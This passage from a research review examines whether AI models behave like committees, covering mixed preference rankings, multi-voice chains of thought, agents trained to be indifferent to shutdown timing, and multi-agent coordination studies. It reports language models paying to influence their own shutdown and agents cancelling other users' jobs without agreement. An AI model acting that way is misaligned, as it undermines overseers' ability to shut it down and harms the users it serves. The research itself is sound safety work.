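This doesn't by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues' utility functions, because they allow each outcome to have its own spread. If three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, a model picks the first over the second 92% of the time but the first over the third only 65% of the time. But these functions can't produce a cycle in which each outcome is picked over the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than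 an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Several consistent rankings can combine to produce circular preferences. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixtures usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

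The measure used to count the rankings equals 1 if one ranking accounts for every answer and 2 if two rankings each account for half. On the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers. The highest counts are the least certain, because the method recovered up to four rankings well from simulated data but did worse with five.

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked the 50 cities by population, it put Denver 41st in its main ranking but third in two others, which together account for 41% of its answers. Denver has only one population, so the model was confused about a fact. Even for the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues say only that models choose as if they had several rankings. They haven't checked the rankings against the models' internal workings, and correlated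 noise could produce similar patterns.

They call a model of this kind a "parliament of thoughts", but for each question it picks one ranking at random and follows only that one, unlike a committee with vetoes. A veto committee can't have circular preferences, so the circular preferences are evidence against vetoes. If rankings with 30% of the weight favour an offer, and the model draws a new ranking each time, an outsider who makes the same offer ten times has a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, whereas a veto committee would refuse every time.

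### Voices in a chain of thought

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer. This text sometimes reads like an argument between several people. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. Another language model labelled the conversational behaviour in each text, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human's.

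Compared with texts from the ordinary model built from the same base, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers, 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective, and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation of opposing views. QwQ-32B's texts were 29 points more likely to contain a clash of perspectives. These comparisons control for problem difficulty and text length.

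The dialogue seems to help the models reason. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate. In another experiment, they rewarded a model only for correct, properly formatted answers, and it began to question itself and shift perspective.

Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing parts that talk to each other, but the voices don't have separate interests the way committee members do. They disagree about how to solve a problem, and the training rewards them all for the same correct answer. In the terms of Critch's theorem, they resemble members with the same utility function but different beliefs. Nothing in the experiments gives a voice its own stake in the outcome or the power to block an answer.

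### Agents trained to have gaps

Thornley's proposal for shutdown requires agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to have such preferences. Each agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. A coin of value c in round i earns it

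λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length of life, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can. It earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns 0.95 if it repeats the first length and 1.05 if it switches. Over 32 rounds, an agent that always chose the same length would earn about 16, while one that tossed a fair coin each time would earn about 33 on average. The agent can't alternate between the lengths because it doesn't remember its last choice. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible in each.

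The researchers measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing both equally often. Agents trained this way scored 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents rewarded only for coins. They collected 90% of the coin value available in a life of the length they chose, compared with 94% for the coin-only agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that this measure of performance is relative to the length of the life. An agent scores 100% for collecting the best coin it can reach in a short life, even if a longer life offers a better one.

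In a further test, the researchers varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other and stopped dividing by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values between a tenth and ten times, though an agent that scores 0.5 still chooses one length about 89% of the time. The test resembles adding a dollar to the egg, but the researchers trained new agents for each value. The test therefore shows how well the training works with unequal rewards, but it doesn't show whether a better coin would sway an already trained agent.

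Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them on 200 grids not used in training. Neutrality was about 0.75 to 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. These agents also collected 11% to 18% more of what was available than agents trained in the ordinary way, perhaps because randomising kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

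A later version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, applies the method to two language models. After training on 2,048 prompts about choices between short and long lives, each model faced 500 new prompts of the same kind and then 500 of a different kind. In the second set, the model could make a longer life more likely by accepting a lower score for each length of life. Doing so always raised its expected score overall.

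| Model | Chance of choosing the longer life | Chance of paying to influence shutdown | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 99.5% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 49% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 79% | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 50% | 23% | 0% |

The models learned to choose between lengths almost exactly at random, and much of the effect carried over to a situation they hadn't trained on. But they still give something up to influence shutdown fairly often, which an agent with the intended preferences would never do. In extra checks, Qwen became willing to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score for each length, as it should. Llama remained reluctant even then, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general.

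The theory connects the two kinds of prompt through an assumption that Thornley illustrates with ice cream. You get a free ice cream, a wheel decides the flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. If the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, you should refuse. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one length more likely.

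Even an agent trained perfectly in this way wouldn't bargain like a veto committee. Thornley argues that a capable agent never rules out any length of life completely, because no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. Every real option therefore offers some chance of every length, and the agent can rank all such options. The gaps in its preferences shape what it learns in training, but its preferences are complete once people use it, so an outsider who traded with it would face a single utility function.

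The gaps in the agent's preferences don't prevent it from creating other agents either. According to a reply to a reader's question about *Towards shutdownable agents*, it would create them if doing so looked good enough for every length of time it might run. Exact copies would share its preferences, and it wouldn't give up anything to hide them from its overseers.

### One agent for everyone or one each

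Some AI systems clearly have parts because they are built from several agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team in which each user has a separate agent with a single coordinator that serves every user. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users' requests compete for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table gives results for two of the models, with agents that could message each other. Scores are percentages of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where they are the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without leaving another patient unbooked.

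| Task | Model | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Sharing a computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code before a deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Merging code before a deadline | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Booking patients who give details over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 70 |
| Booking patients who give details over several calls | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 45 |

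In a fourth task, a group made a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents could mostly act without each other's consent, so vetoes don't explain these failures. In the budget task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run without agreement, while Claude Opus 5 never did. (A language model judged whether there was agreement, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.) In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

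Poor procedure accounts for much of the gap, since the teams improved while keeping their separate users. With clearer instructions, the clinic team using Claude Opus 5 went from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios, above its coordinator's 84%. The researchers also reran group orders that had failed. With Claude Opus 5, rerunning them unchanged met the request in 46% of cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%, while letting only a team leader place the order made almost no difference.

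Giving every agent a veto might make some of these problems worse. As budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. If every agent had been required to approve each decision, the inactive ones would have blocked everything, so a team with vetoes would need a rule about whether silence counts as consent.

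The budget and code-merging scores measure total value, which suits a coordinator that acts much like a weighted-sum committee. Such a coordinator can drop a low-value job without asking its owner. A veto would protect the owner but might lower the total. The study doesn't include such a rule.

The teams in *Worse Together* don't bargain with an outsider either. Paliskara and colleagues review earlier work that includes agents that trade in a simulated market or schedule meetings for different people, but no team whose members have conflicting goals and negotiate as one party with someone else. None of the other experiments described here does this either. A direct test would have the same AI models negotiate with an outsider under different internal rules, such as a veto for each member, a majority vote or a single coordinator. Varying what the outsider knows about the members would then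 show whether vetoes win the better terms that the bargaining models predict, and how many deals they prevent.
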